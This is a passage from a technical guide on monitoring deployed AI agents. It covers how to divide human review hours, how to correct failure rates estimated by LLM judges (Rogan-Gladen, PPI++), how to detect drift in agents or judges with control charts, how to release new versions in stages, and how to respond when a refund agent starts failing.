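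Companies that automate most of their checking still have people read a sample for this reason. At Pinterest, a language model labels the posts, and people check a random subset of its labels. The monitoring vendor Datadog says one use of its human review queues is to check a model judge's accuracy.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a company decides separately what to record, what to score and what to read. It should record every run, because nobody can go back and examine one that wasn't recorded. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, advises its customers to record all of their agents' runs, since sampling either captures a run in full or loses it entirely. Software can also apply rules to every run, because this costs almost nothing. Whether a model judge should read every run too depends on its price and on how much harm one missed run could do. Whatever the company decides,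 people still have to read the same number of runs to find out how good the judge is.

### Dividing 800 hours among 40 agents

If people read 200 runs per agent each month, the company needs 8,000 reviews. At six minutes each, these take 800 hours, the work of six to seven full-time reviewers. At $30 an hour, they cost $24,000. The sample covers only 1.3% of the company's 600,000 monthly runs, but it fits the advice on hamel.dev to read at least 100 fresh traces per review cycle, typically two to four weeks.

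The actual total would be somewhat higher than 800 hours. If clinicians have to review the two insurance agents' work at 20 minutes a run, those 400 reviews take 133 hours instead of 40. The 800 hours also exclude approvals and same-day checks, which take five and a half hours a day for the refund agent alone.

If every agent failed 5% of the time, the combined sample would give the company-wide failure rate to within half a percentage point, but each agent's own rate only to within 3 points. The company-wide rate would be of limited use because it could stay at 5% while one agent got much worse and several others improved slightly.

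Equal shares are easy to defend but wasteful. An agent that writes meeting summaries may fail in 10% of its runs and cost each reader a minute of confusion, while an agent that orders stock could fill a warehouse with the wrong kettles. The company should spend more time on an agent if it makes many runs, if one failure could do serious harm, or if nobody yet knows how often it fails. One possible division is:

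| Use | Reviews a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random runs from each of the 40 agents | 4,000 | 400 |
| 200 more from each of the ten agents that could do the most harm | 2,000 | 200 |
| Complaints, large sums, unusual requests and other suspicious runs | 1,500 | 150 |
| Reserve for new versions and incidents | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 8,000 | 800 |

For each of the 30 less risky agents, the margin of error is about 4 points at a 5% failure rate. If reviewers find no failures in an agent's 100 runs, its failure rate is probably below 3%, which may be good enough for meeting summaries. The company shouldn't reduce this minimum to zero, even for an agent with an excellent record, because its record won't show new failures if nobody reads its work.

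The ten riskiest agents get 300 reviews each, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points with simple random sampling. If their judges worked as well as the refund agent's, reading 150 flagged and 150 unflagged runs per agent would reduce the margin of error to 2 points.

An agent's most dangerous actions may be too rare for a random sample to cover well. Suppose the stock agent places an order above $10,000 in ten of its 500 daily runs. The 300 runs sampled for review each month would include about six of these orders. The company could instead treat the large orders as a separate group and review all 300 of them each month, which would take 30 hours. This would eliminate sampling error for the large orders, and the random sample would only have to cover the other runs.

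The team can direct the 1,500 reviews of suspicious runs to wherever it expects to learn most that month. Reviewers should label these runs as targeted when they record their verdicts. Otherwise someone will eventually add them to the random sample, and an agent will appear to get worse in months when the team finds more of its mistakes.

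## Estimating the true failure rate from automatic and human verdicts

At the end of November, the company has two sets of verdicts on the refund agent. The model judge has graded all 15,000 runs and passed 13,050 of them, or 87%. Reviewers have read a random sample of 200 runs and accepted 190, or 95%. The judge's figure is eight percentage points too low. The reviewers' figure doesn't have this bias, but because it comes from only 200 runs, its margin of error is 3 points.

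Several statistical methods combine many unreliable automatic verdicts with a few reliable human ones. When an agent rarely fails, some of these methods estimate the failure rate less precisely than the 200 human verdicts alone.

### Why the judge's raw pass rate is wrong

A run can get a pass from the judge in two ways: it is acceptable and the judge recognizes this, or it is a failure and the judge misses it. Let *θ* be the agent's true pass rate, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The share of runs that the judge passes, *p*, is then:

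*p* = *θ* × *q*₁ + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *q*₀)

For the refund judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87.

Missed failures add 1.5 points to the reported pass rate, and false alarms subtract 9.5. False alarms have the larger effect because the agent has 19 acceptable runs for every failure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the direction of the bias depends on how good the agent is. A judge with these error rates reports the right figure only for an agent with a true pass rate of 75%. It underrates agents above that level and overrates those below it, so an agent that passes half its runs would score 60%.

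The judge also shrinks the differences between agents. If two agents have true pass rates of 95% and 85%, the judge's verdicts give 87% and 81%, which reduces the measured gap from ten points to six.

Judging more runs doesn't correct the bias in the judge's raw pass rate. With 15,000 runs, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the company would be very confident in the wrong figure of 87%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates at 21 true pass rates between 0% and 100%, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. At all but a few of those pass rates, the 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw figure almost never contained the true rate.

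### Working backwards from the judge's errors

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse their effect. Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives:

*p* = *θ* × (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀)

Subtracting (1 − *q*₀) from both sides and dividing by (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) then gives the true pass rate:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the refund judge, it gives (0.87 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.57/0.6 = 0.95, which is the right answer.

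The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The refund judge's *J* is 0.6. The correction is impossible when *J* is 0. For example, a judge that passes every run gives every agent a 100% pass rate, which can't be used to recover the agent's real performance.

In practice, the company has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which consists of runs that both people and the judge have assessed. The 200 reviewed runs can serve as one. Suppose the judge passed 171 of the 190 runs that reviewers accepted and failed seven of the ten that they rejected. These results match the judge's true error rates, but another 200 runs would give somewhat different ones. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate that takes this into account:

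variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of runs the judge assessed, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of failures and acceptable runs in the calibration set. The three terms in the square brackets reflect the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, specificity and sensitivity. With 15,000 judged runs, ten failures and 190 acceptable runs, the 95% margin of error is 7.2 percentage points.

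Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the estimate of the judge's sensitivity. The 190 acceptable runs establish it only to within about 4 points, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error. If the measured sensitivity had been 94% instead of 90%, the corrected pass rate would have been 89%, and at 86% it would have been an impossible 102%. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend adjusts for small samples and cuts off impossible values. For the refund agent's failure rate, it runs from 0% to about 13%.

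Finding more failures to label would not solve this problem. With 100 failures and 100 acceptable runs, the margin would grow to 9.4 points, because the company would know less about the judge's sensitivity. Lee and colleagues propose a method for choosing a better split, but even the best split of 200 labels, about 15 failures and 185 acceptable runs, would leave the refund agent's margin at 7.2 points.

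A company can also get a badly wrong estimate by calibrating on runs that it selected using the judge's verdicts. In the earlier sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, the judge passed 98 of the 171 acceptable runs and failed 27 of the 29 failures. If the company used these counts directly, it would calculate a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 93%, and the correction would give a pass rate of 159%. It has to weight the flagged and unflagged runs by their shares of all runs before it calculates the error rates.

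### When the human labels do better by themselves

The 200 calibration runs are also a random sample of the agent's work, so the 95% acceptance rate from reviewers is itself an estimate of the pass rate, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction combines the same 200 labels with 15,000 verdicts from the judge, but its margin is more than twice as wide. The company would need about 1,230 labels to reduce that margin to 3.0 points.

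Extra data makes the estimate worse because the correction uses the human labels to measure the judge's errors but doesn't directly use the reviewers' 95% acceptance rate on the sample.

Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats human labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, their result implies that both must be at least about 85% if the agent passes half its runs. This minimum rises as the agent improves, reaching about 96% when the agent passes 95% of its runs.

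They also tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. To decide whether to use the correction, a company therefore has to put the judge's error rates on its own runs into the formula rather than rely on the judge's reputation.

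### Starting from the human labels instead

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts with the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the method by adding a weight, *λ*, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

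The part in brackets tests whether the sample was lucky. Suppose the 200 runs had included six failures instead of ten, so that reviewers accepted 97%. The judge would typically have passed about 88% of this sample, compared with 87% of the other 14,800 runs. This suggests the sample was a little better than the agent's usual work, so the estimate should come down from 97%.

The best value of *λ* depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the reviewers':

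*λ* = Cov(human, judge)/[(1 + *m*/*N*) × Var(judge)]

Cov is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Var is the variance of the judge's verdicts, *m* is the number of labeled runs, and *N* is the number of runs that only the judge assessed. For the refund judge, *λ* is about 0.25. In the lucky sample, this weight would lower the estimate from 97% to 96.75%, removing only an eighth of the error.

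The judge adds so little because most of its flags are false alarms. In a typical sample of 200 runs, it flags 19 acceptable runs and seven failures. If it flags 30 runs in another sample, that is probably because of a few more false alarms, which are no guide to how many failures the sample contains. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers' is only 0.15, the same figure that limited the savings under Kim's formula. PPI++ multiplies the margin by roughly √(1 − 0.15), reducing it from 3.0 points to 2.8.

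| Method | Data it uses | Average estimate of the pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 15,000 judge verdicts | 87% | 0.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Judge verdicts and 200 human labels | About 95% | 7.2 points |
| PPI without the weight (*λ* = 1) | The same | 95% | 4.5 points |
| Human labels alone (*λ* = 0) | 200 human labels | 95% | 3.0 points |
| PPI++ (*λ* = 0.25) | Judge verdicts and 200 human labels | 95% | 2.8 points |

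Without the weight, PPI is also worse than human labels alone, because it relies on a mediocre judge as heavily as on a perfect one. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *λ* to prevent this. As the judge gets worse, *λ* falls towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels. When they estimated the share of spiral galaxies among more than 1.3 million images, combining a good image classifier with up to 1,000 human labels gave much narrower intervals than the labels alone.

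For the refund agent, the gain hardly justifies the extra calculation. The judge's verdicts are more useful earlier, when the company is choosing which 200 runs people will read. The best split of flagged and unflagged runs reduced the margin to 2.4 points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ranking holds beyond this one example. In large samples, even PPI without the weight is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight unless it uses further information about the runs. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

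They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labeled and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, so the widest covered almost every possible answer.

However, each comparison had only 41 to 49 labeled votes, and the ordinary formula for that many human labels gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ was much better than the other ways of using these judges, but it seems to have been no better than using the human labels alone.

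*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach, constrained maximum likelihood, which looks for the pass rate that best explains all the verdicts, given limits on the judge's error rates. One version lets those rates differ between kinds of output, which could suit a refund judge that is reliable on refusals but poor at assessing photos. The company would still need enough labeled runs of each kind to estimate the rates.

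### What a better judge would change

Improving the judge helps, but how much depends on the type of improvement. The table assumes the same 200 human labels and an agent with a true pass rate of 95%. Its last column gives the number of human labels needed for an equally precise estimate without a judge.

| Judge | Judge's raw pass rate | Rogan-Gladen margin | PPI++ margin | Equivalent human labels |
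|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% (the refund judge) | 87% | 7.2 points | 2.8 points | 235 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 86% | 5.2 points | 2.6 points | 266 |
| Sensitivity 99%, specificity 70% | 96% | 2.9 points | 2.1 points | 421 |
| Sensitivity 99%, specificity 90% | 95% | 1.9 points | 1.6 points | 715 |

If the judge catches 90% of failures instead of 70%, the estimate barely improves. Cutting its false alarms from 10% of acceptable runs to 1% makes the 200 labels as informative as 421, even though the judge still misses 30% of failures. A team that mainly wants to find and fix failures might choose the higher catch rate, since it reveals more of them.

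A sensitivity of 99% is hard to reach. The false alarms of the refund agent's three judges add up, so each judge could wrongly fail only about 0.3% of acceptable runs.

The raw pass rates in the table are a poor guide to the quality of the judges. The judge with 99% sensitivity and 70% specificity gives a pass rate of 96%, close to the true rate, partly because its false alarms and missed failures nearly cancel out. For an agent with a true pass rate of 70%, the same judge would give 78%.

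*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels required if it agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model under evaluation succeeds. The result applies to any method that is right on average and combines a random sample of human labels with any number of judge verdicts.

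The limit applies to the refund judge because it agrees with reviewers on 89% of runs, which is below the agent's 95% pass rate. At best, a judge of this kind could make 200 human labels as informative as 400, and the refund judge makes them as informative as 235. Judging another million runs would add little, because the main constraint is the number of human labels.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, the judge's verdicts can be uncorrelated with the truth and save no labels.

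Their experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem does not depend on which models a company uses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judges that gave pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, the gain was less than a factor of two for every model.

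The theorem allows larger savings when judging a task is easier than doing it. If a judge's error rate is *ε* times that of the model it assesses, the limit rises from 2 to 2/*ε*. The best judge in the table is wrong on 1.45% of runs, compared with the agent's 5%, so *ε* is 0.29 and the limit is about 6.9. The actual gain is about 3.6. A refund judge might come close to this if it can see the payment ledger and knows how each case ended, but a judge of investment advice has no such advantage. Dorner and colleagues also found that a judge saves more labels when it gives a probability instead of only a verdict, though the limit of 2 still held in their test of a judge weaker than the model it assessed.

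### One judge for many agents

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates across agents can produce worse failure-rate estimates than the judge's raw verdicts. Companies may want to reuse them because human labels are expensive. A company with 40 agents, for example, could measure the error rates once, on the refund agent, and apply them to the other 39. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this because its calibration set describes the judge and not any particular agent.

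Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates introduces bias when the judge is better at assessing one model than the other. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two models with a true gap of 5 points. The judge's *J* was 0.3 on one model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the other. The bias grew with the difference in *J*. When *J* reached 0.6 on the second model, the corrected gap was further from the truth than the raw one, and its confidence interval contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly stable throughout.

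A test with real models produced a more serious failure. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma got 76.6% right and Qwen 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the reasoning behind each answer without seeing the final choice. Fiedler based the shared calibration only on labels for Qwen's answers, as a company might if it had labels for its current model and wanted to try a new one.

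| Method | Gemma 3's lead, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma 3's lead, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 | 13.7 |

With shared calibration, the better model appeared to be 22 to 33 points worse, and neither 95% interval included zero. A company that relied on this result would have confidently kept the weaker model. Separate calibration for the Rogan-Gladen correction removed the false confidence, but its intervals were about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size.

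Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. A company that calculated *J* for each model would have seen that shared calibration could mislead. But Fiedler also found that on mathematics questions, the judges' *J* values did not clearly differ between the models. Shared calibration still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

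The same thing could happen to the company's agents. Suppose its invoice agent has a true pass rate of 97%, compared with 95% for the refund agent. The invoice agent writes terse notes, and the judge wrongly fails 20% of its acceptable runs, compared with 10% of the refund agent's. The judge therefore passes 78.5% of the invoice agent's runs. Correcting this with the refund agent's error rates gives a pass rate of 81%. The company would believe that the invoice agent fails nearly four times as often as the refund agent, when it fails less often.

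The size of this error follows from Fiedler's formula for the bias. If the company uses the judge's error rates on agent B to correct the results of agent A, the bias is:

bias = [*θ*A × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *θ*A) × (difference in specificity)]/*J*B

Each difference is the judge's rate on agent A minus its rate on agent B. For the invoice agent, the bias is 0.97 × (−0.10)/0.6, or about −16 points. Most deployed agents pass most of their runs, so a small difference in the judge's sensitivity adds far more bias than the same difference in its specificity.

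Each agent therefore needs its own human labels, and so does each new version that writes or fails differently. The plan for 800 hours of review already includes at least 100 random runs from every agent each month, so the company doesn't need to share calibration between agents to save work.

The company would struggle to prove that the judge treats two agents equally, because a month's sample from the refund agent includes about ten failures. If the judge catches seven of them, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The company could combine several months of labels if neither the agent nor the judge had changed over that period.

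### When old labels remain valid

Lee and colleagues claim that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the new runs differ from the calibration set, while PPI does not. They allow the share of failures to change but assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's results seem to conflict with this claim, but they apply to cases where the sensitivity and specificity change.

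Suppose the refund agent's pass rate falls from 95% to 85% in December because it makes more of its usual mistakes. Since the mistakes are of the same kind, the judge's error rates stay the same, and its raw pass rate falls from 87% to 81%. With November's calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true rate, (0.81 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 85%. PPI++ with November's labels starts from the old 95% and subtracts a quarter of the six-point fall, giving 93.5%.

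Now suppose the shop extends its return window without updating the policy text. The agent wrongly refuses a tenth of its customers, and the true pass rate falls to 85%. The judge uses the same outdated text, so it passes 90% of those refusals, the same rate as for acceptable runs. Its raw pass rate stays at 87%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 95%. Neither method can detect the new failures from labels collected before the change.

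A new random sample of 200 runs would contain about 30 failures in either case, and reviewers who know about the longer return window would find them. PPI++ is also unbiased if its labels come from the same month as the runs it is measuring. The Rogan-Gladen correction is most useful when a company can't get new labels and has good reason to think the agent still makes the same kinds of mistakes. Lee and colleagues discuss an extension in which the judge's error rates depend on known features of a run, such as its length, but this can't account for a new type of failure that nobody has labeled.

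### What to state when reporting a failure rate

Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting results from model judges. It includes saying whether the figures are raw or corrected, where the calibration labels came from, what the confidence intervals cover, and how accurate the judge is. Adapted to the refund agent, with details about the reviewers added, a report for November could contain the following:

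| What to state | Refund agent, November |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A run that breaks any of the six criteria, including a skipped policy check |
| Which runs the figure covers | All 15,000 runs by one version of the agent |
| How the company chose the runs people read | 200 at random, with no runs from complaints or other targeted reviews |
| Estimated failure rate | 5%, with a 95% range of 2.7% to 9.0% |
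| Method | Human verdicts alone |
| Judge's raw result | 13% of runs failed, not corrected |
| Judge's sensitivity on this agent | 90% (171 of 190), with a range of 85% to 94% |
| Judge's specificity on this agent | 70% (7 of 10), with a range of 40% to 89% |
| Agreement between reviewers | The same verdict on 48 of 50 runs that two people read separately |

The range of 2.7% to 9.0% doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, which would also carry over into estimates from the correction and PPI++. If the company has tested its reviewers with planted failures, it should also report how many they caught.

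A comparison between two agents needs its own margin of error. If reviewers read 200 runs from each agent and find failure rates of 5% and 8%, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 5 points, so chance alone could explain the gap. If the report uses the automatic judge's verdicts to compare the agents, it should also give the judge's error rates for each agent.

If nobody has reviewed an agent's runs, the company can report only the judge's verdicts. It can say that the judge passed 87% of runs, but it has no evidence that the agent succeeded in 87% of them.

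## Noticing changes over time and acting on failures

The refund agent's 5% failure rate describes one version of the agent doing one month's work. In December, any of these changes could make it wrong:

- The supplier replaces or adjusts the model, sometimes without an announcement. In March 2023, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers' forum posts revealed a change in GPT-4 about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had sounded.
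- Someone edits the agent's instructions.
- The data or tools change, as when the shop extends its return window but not the policy text.
- Different customers arrive, such as people returning Christmas gifts that somebody else bought.
- The model judge changes, so the measured failure rate moves while the agent stays the same.

Few of these changes produce an error message. *AI Assurance* (2026) therefore recommends running the release test continuously, as well as before each release. But one failed task is weak evidence of a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, with no new model version. The paper suggests that the supplier may have made an unannounced change, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain the failure. Several attempts on each day would have helped to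 distinguish between these explanations.

### Telling a worse agent from a changed judge

The refund judge normally flags 13% of runs. If the agent's failure rate doubled to 10%, the judge would flag 16%. But if the judge became a little stricter and wrongly failed 13% of acceptable runs instead of 10%, it would also flag about 16%, and the company's dashboard would look the same in both cases.

The company can check whether the judge has changed by having it regrade a fixed set of runs that already have human verdicts. The saved runs never change, so a shift in the verdicts on them must come from the judge. November's 200 reviewed runs are a good start, but they contain only ten failures, so the company should add more failures from its targeted reviews. Regrading 200 runs with all three judges costs $27. A judge can give the same run different verdicts on different days, so the company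 should first regrade the set a few times to learn how much the results normally vary.

| Verdicts on the fixed runs | What happens to live runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The judge flags more | The agent, its data or its customers changed |
| Changed | The judge flags more or fewer | The judge changed, and the agent may have changed too |
| Unchanged | The judge flags the usual share, but people find more failures | The agent has a new kind of failure that the judge misses |

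*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method on chatbot answers and summaries that people had already rated. The judge regraded one of 200 fixed items for every five new ones. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the method detected the change in all 60 trials on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 fixed items, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 trials on each.

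A stricter judge is more dangerous because it makes a healthy agent look worse. Li gave the judge harsher instructions and waited for 300 more items before attributing the drop to the agent. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 trials on chatbot answers and in every trial on summaries. The refund agent handles 300 items in less than a day. But Li's judges gave scores, and a pass-or-fail judge may need more fixed runs because each verdict contains less information.

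Fixed runs are also useful before a planned change of judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each. Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 calls before any switch. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient, the company can correct for that. If it ranks the work differently, the company has to rescore old work before comparing results. If it no longer separates good work from bad, the company shouldn't use it.

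Updating an LLM judge to a newer version can make it better or worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that grade essays. Agreement with human graders rose after two updates, fell after two and showed no clear change after the other.

### A weekly alarm

A control chart plots a measurement over time and sounds an alarm when it crosses a limit. Suppose people read 50 random runs by the refund agent each week, and the alarm sounds if at least six are failures. At the usual 5% failure rate, 50 runs contain 2.5 failures on average. The chance of a false alarm in any week is:

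P(6 or more) = 1 − Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to 5

This comes to 3.8%, or one false alarm every six months. But a company with 40 such agents would get about 1.5 a week.

The alarm is also slow. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, the alarm sounds in only 38% of weeks, so the company waits an average of 2.6 weeks (1/0.38) to hear it. By then, the refund agent has made about 450 more failures than usual.

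Fifty reviews a week for every agent would take slightly more than the 800 hours a month the company planned for all its reviews. Under that plan, 30 of the agents get 100 random reviews a month, or about 23 a week, so a doubling would take longer to notice.

Cumulative charts use the same reviews more efficiently because they don't start again from zero each week. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend one for monitoring surgeons. After each case, the chart's total becomes:

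*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *m*ₜ)

Here *m*ₜ is log(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)) after a failure and log(1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)) after an acceptable run, where *p* is the usual failure rate and *R* is the multiple of the usual odds of failure that the chart should detect. With *p* at 5% and *R* at 2, a failure adds 0.64 and an acceptable run subtracts 0.05. About 13 acceptable runs cancel one failure, while five failures close together push the total past an alarm limit of 2.9. Steiner and Woodall found that this limit gives about one false alarm per 1,300 cases, nearly the same rate as the weekly alarm. The table gives approximate waiting times for the cumulative charts.

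| Alarm | Reviews a week | False alarms a week across 40 agents | Average wait after failures double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in a week | 23 | 1.0 | 5.2 weeks |
| 6 failures in a week | 50 | 1.5 | 2.6 weeks |
| 10 failures in a week | 100 | 1.1 | 1.8 weeks |
| Cumulative, limit 2.9 | 50 | 1.5 | 2.2 weeks |
| 8 failures in a week | 50 | 0.13 | 8.2 weeks |
| Cumulative, limit 5.2 | 50 | 0.13 | 4.5 weeks |

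The cumulative chart saves only a few days if the company tolerates 1.5 false alarms a week, but nearly halves the wait if it tolerates only one every two months. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) found an even larger gap in a simulation where the rate of unnecessary bone scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. Each chart received 26 cases a quarter and had a 10% chance of a false alarm over five years. An ordinary chart took 23 quarters to detect the increase, while two cumulative charts took about seven. A chart of a moving average that gives recent cases more weight took 5.5, and the researchers also found it easier to read than the cumulative charts.

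Ordinary charts detect very large shifts slightly faster than cumulative charts, but they are much slower to detect small ones. In the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an ordinary chart takes 2.0 measurements on average to detect a very large shift, and a cumulative chart takes 2.6. For a small shift, the ordinary chart takes 44 and the cumulative chart takes 10. According to the chapter, people often run both.

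When the alarm goes off, the agent's owner should first read the failed runs together, which takes about half an hour for six runs. If it's a false alarm, the failures will probably be the usual mix of mistakes. If four of the six show the same mistake, something has probably changed.

A team can also create false alarms by checking results too often. Li simulated the common practice of running a standard significance test on recent results after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of trials where nothing had changed. A company that wants to check its chart every day has to set the limit to account for daily checks.

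### Faster signals from the judge

The refund judge is too inaccurate to measure the failure rate well, but it can be used to detect a change quickly because it grades all 3,500 runs a week. It normally flags about 455 runs. If failures double and the new ones resemble the old, it flags about 560. An alarm set at 515 flagged runs a week would almost never sound by chance, and it would detect such a doubling in the first week 98% of the time.

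In practice the limit would have to be higher, because the mix of requests also changes from week to week. The signal also works only if the judge hasn't changed and can recognize the failures. If the agent wrongly refuses customers because its policy text is outdated, and the judge reads the same text, the first warning may be customer complaints.

### Releasing a new version in stages

If the shop wants to move the refund agent to a newer model, it should leave the instructions unchanged at first. *AI Assurance* describes changing the model and the instructions together as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination.

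Once the new version passes the release test, the shop can try it on copied traffic. Software sends every live request to both versions, but customers see only the old version's replies, and the new version's payments go to a test ledger. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two versions choose different outcomes:

*D* = the share of requests *x* for which *g*ₒₗd(*x*) ≠ *g*ₙₑw(*x*)

For the refund agent, the outcome *g*(*x*) is a refund, a refusal or a handover to a person. Suppose the versions differ on 140 of one week's 3,500 requests. Reviewers read both runs for each of these, without knowing which version produced which, and find the old version right 84 times and the new one 56 times. The new version makes 28 more wrong decisions, which raises the error rate by 0.8 percentage points. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur only about one time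 in 50. Reviewing the 140 pairs takes 28 hours, whereas measuring such a small difference from separate random samples would take more than 5,000 reviews of each version.

*RADE* points out that this count can't detect changes within the same outcome, such as a different refund amount, so rules should compare the payments too. The shop should also run the old version twice on some requests, because its results will sometimes differ between runs.

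Copied traffic can't show how customers respond to the new version, because customers only reply to the old one. The shop next gives the new version to a small share of customers, chosen at random. At 5%, it would handle 25 requests a day. The shop compares these with the old version's runs from the same days, so that a holiday rush affects both. After two weeks, reviewers could read 350 runs from each version, but the margin of error on the difference would still be about 3 points. That is too wide to rule out a small decline, though this stage can reveal a serious fault before it reaches every customer.

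Before the trial starts, the shop should write down the conditions under which it will return to the old version. These might be a single payment to the wrong customer, six failures in any 50 reviewed runs, or twice as many repeat contacts as the old version gets. To be able to return, the shop also has to keep the old version ready and check that the supplier still offers the model that version uses.

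Some model updates arrive without the customer's consent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its supplier releases a new model version and reinstating it only after it passes validation again. Suspending the refund agent would leave people to handle 500 requests a day, which is 67 hours of work at eight minutes each. The shop may be able to manage that for one day if the release test is ready to run, but not for three weeks while someone writes one. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the shop should do that and choose when to update.

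### What to do when a failure turns up

In the earlier example, the shop extends its return window to 60 days without updating the policy text. If this happens on December 1, the agent starts wrongly refusing 50 customers a day, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 15%. At that failure rate, the alarm has a 78% chance of sounding each week, so the shop finds out after about nine days on average.

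The shop should first stop the harm with the narrowest restriction that works. Here, software can send every request about an order 31 to 60 days old to a person while the agent handles the rest. If nobody understood the fault yet, or if the agent were paying the wrong people, the shop should stop all of the agent's payments.

The next step is to find the other cases. A search of the traces for refusals since December 1 on orders 31 to 60 days old would return about 450. This search is easy because the traces contain dates. For a fault that depends on meaning, such as misjudged photos, a model can suggest similar runs for a person to confirm. Reviewers should then read a random sample of the runs the search left out, because a search finds only the pattern somebody described.

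The shop can then pay the 450 customers and apologize. Mistakes in the customers' favor are harder to repair, since asking for $80 back may lose the shop goodwill worth more than the $80.

Finally, the team fixes the cause, adds the case to the release test and corrects any expected answers that still assume a 30-day window. To prevent a repeat, it can add a daily rule that compares the agent's policy text with the policy on the shop's website. It should also find out which other agents fetch the same text.

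### Three faults in Claude Code

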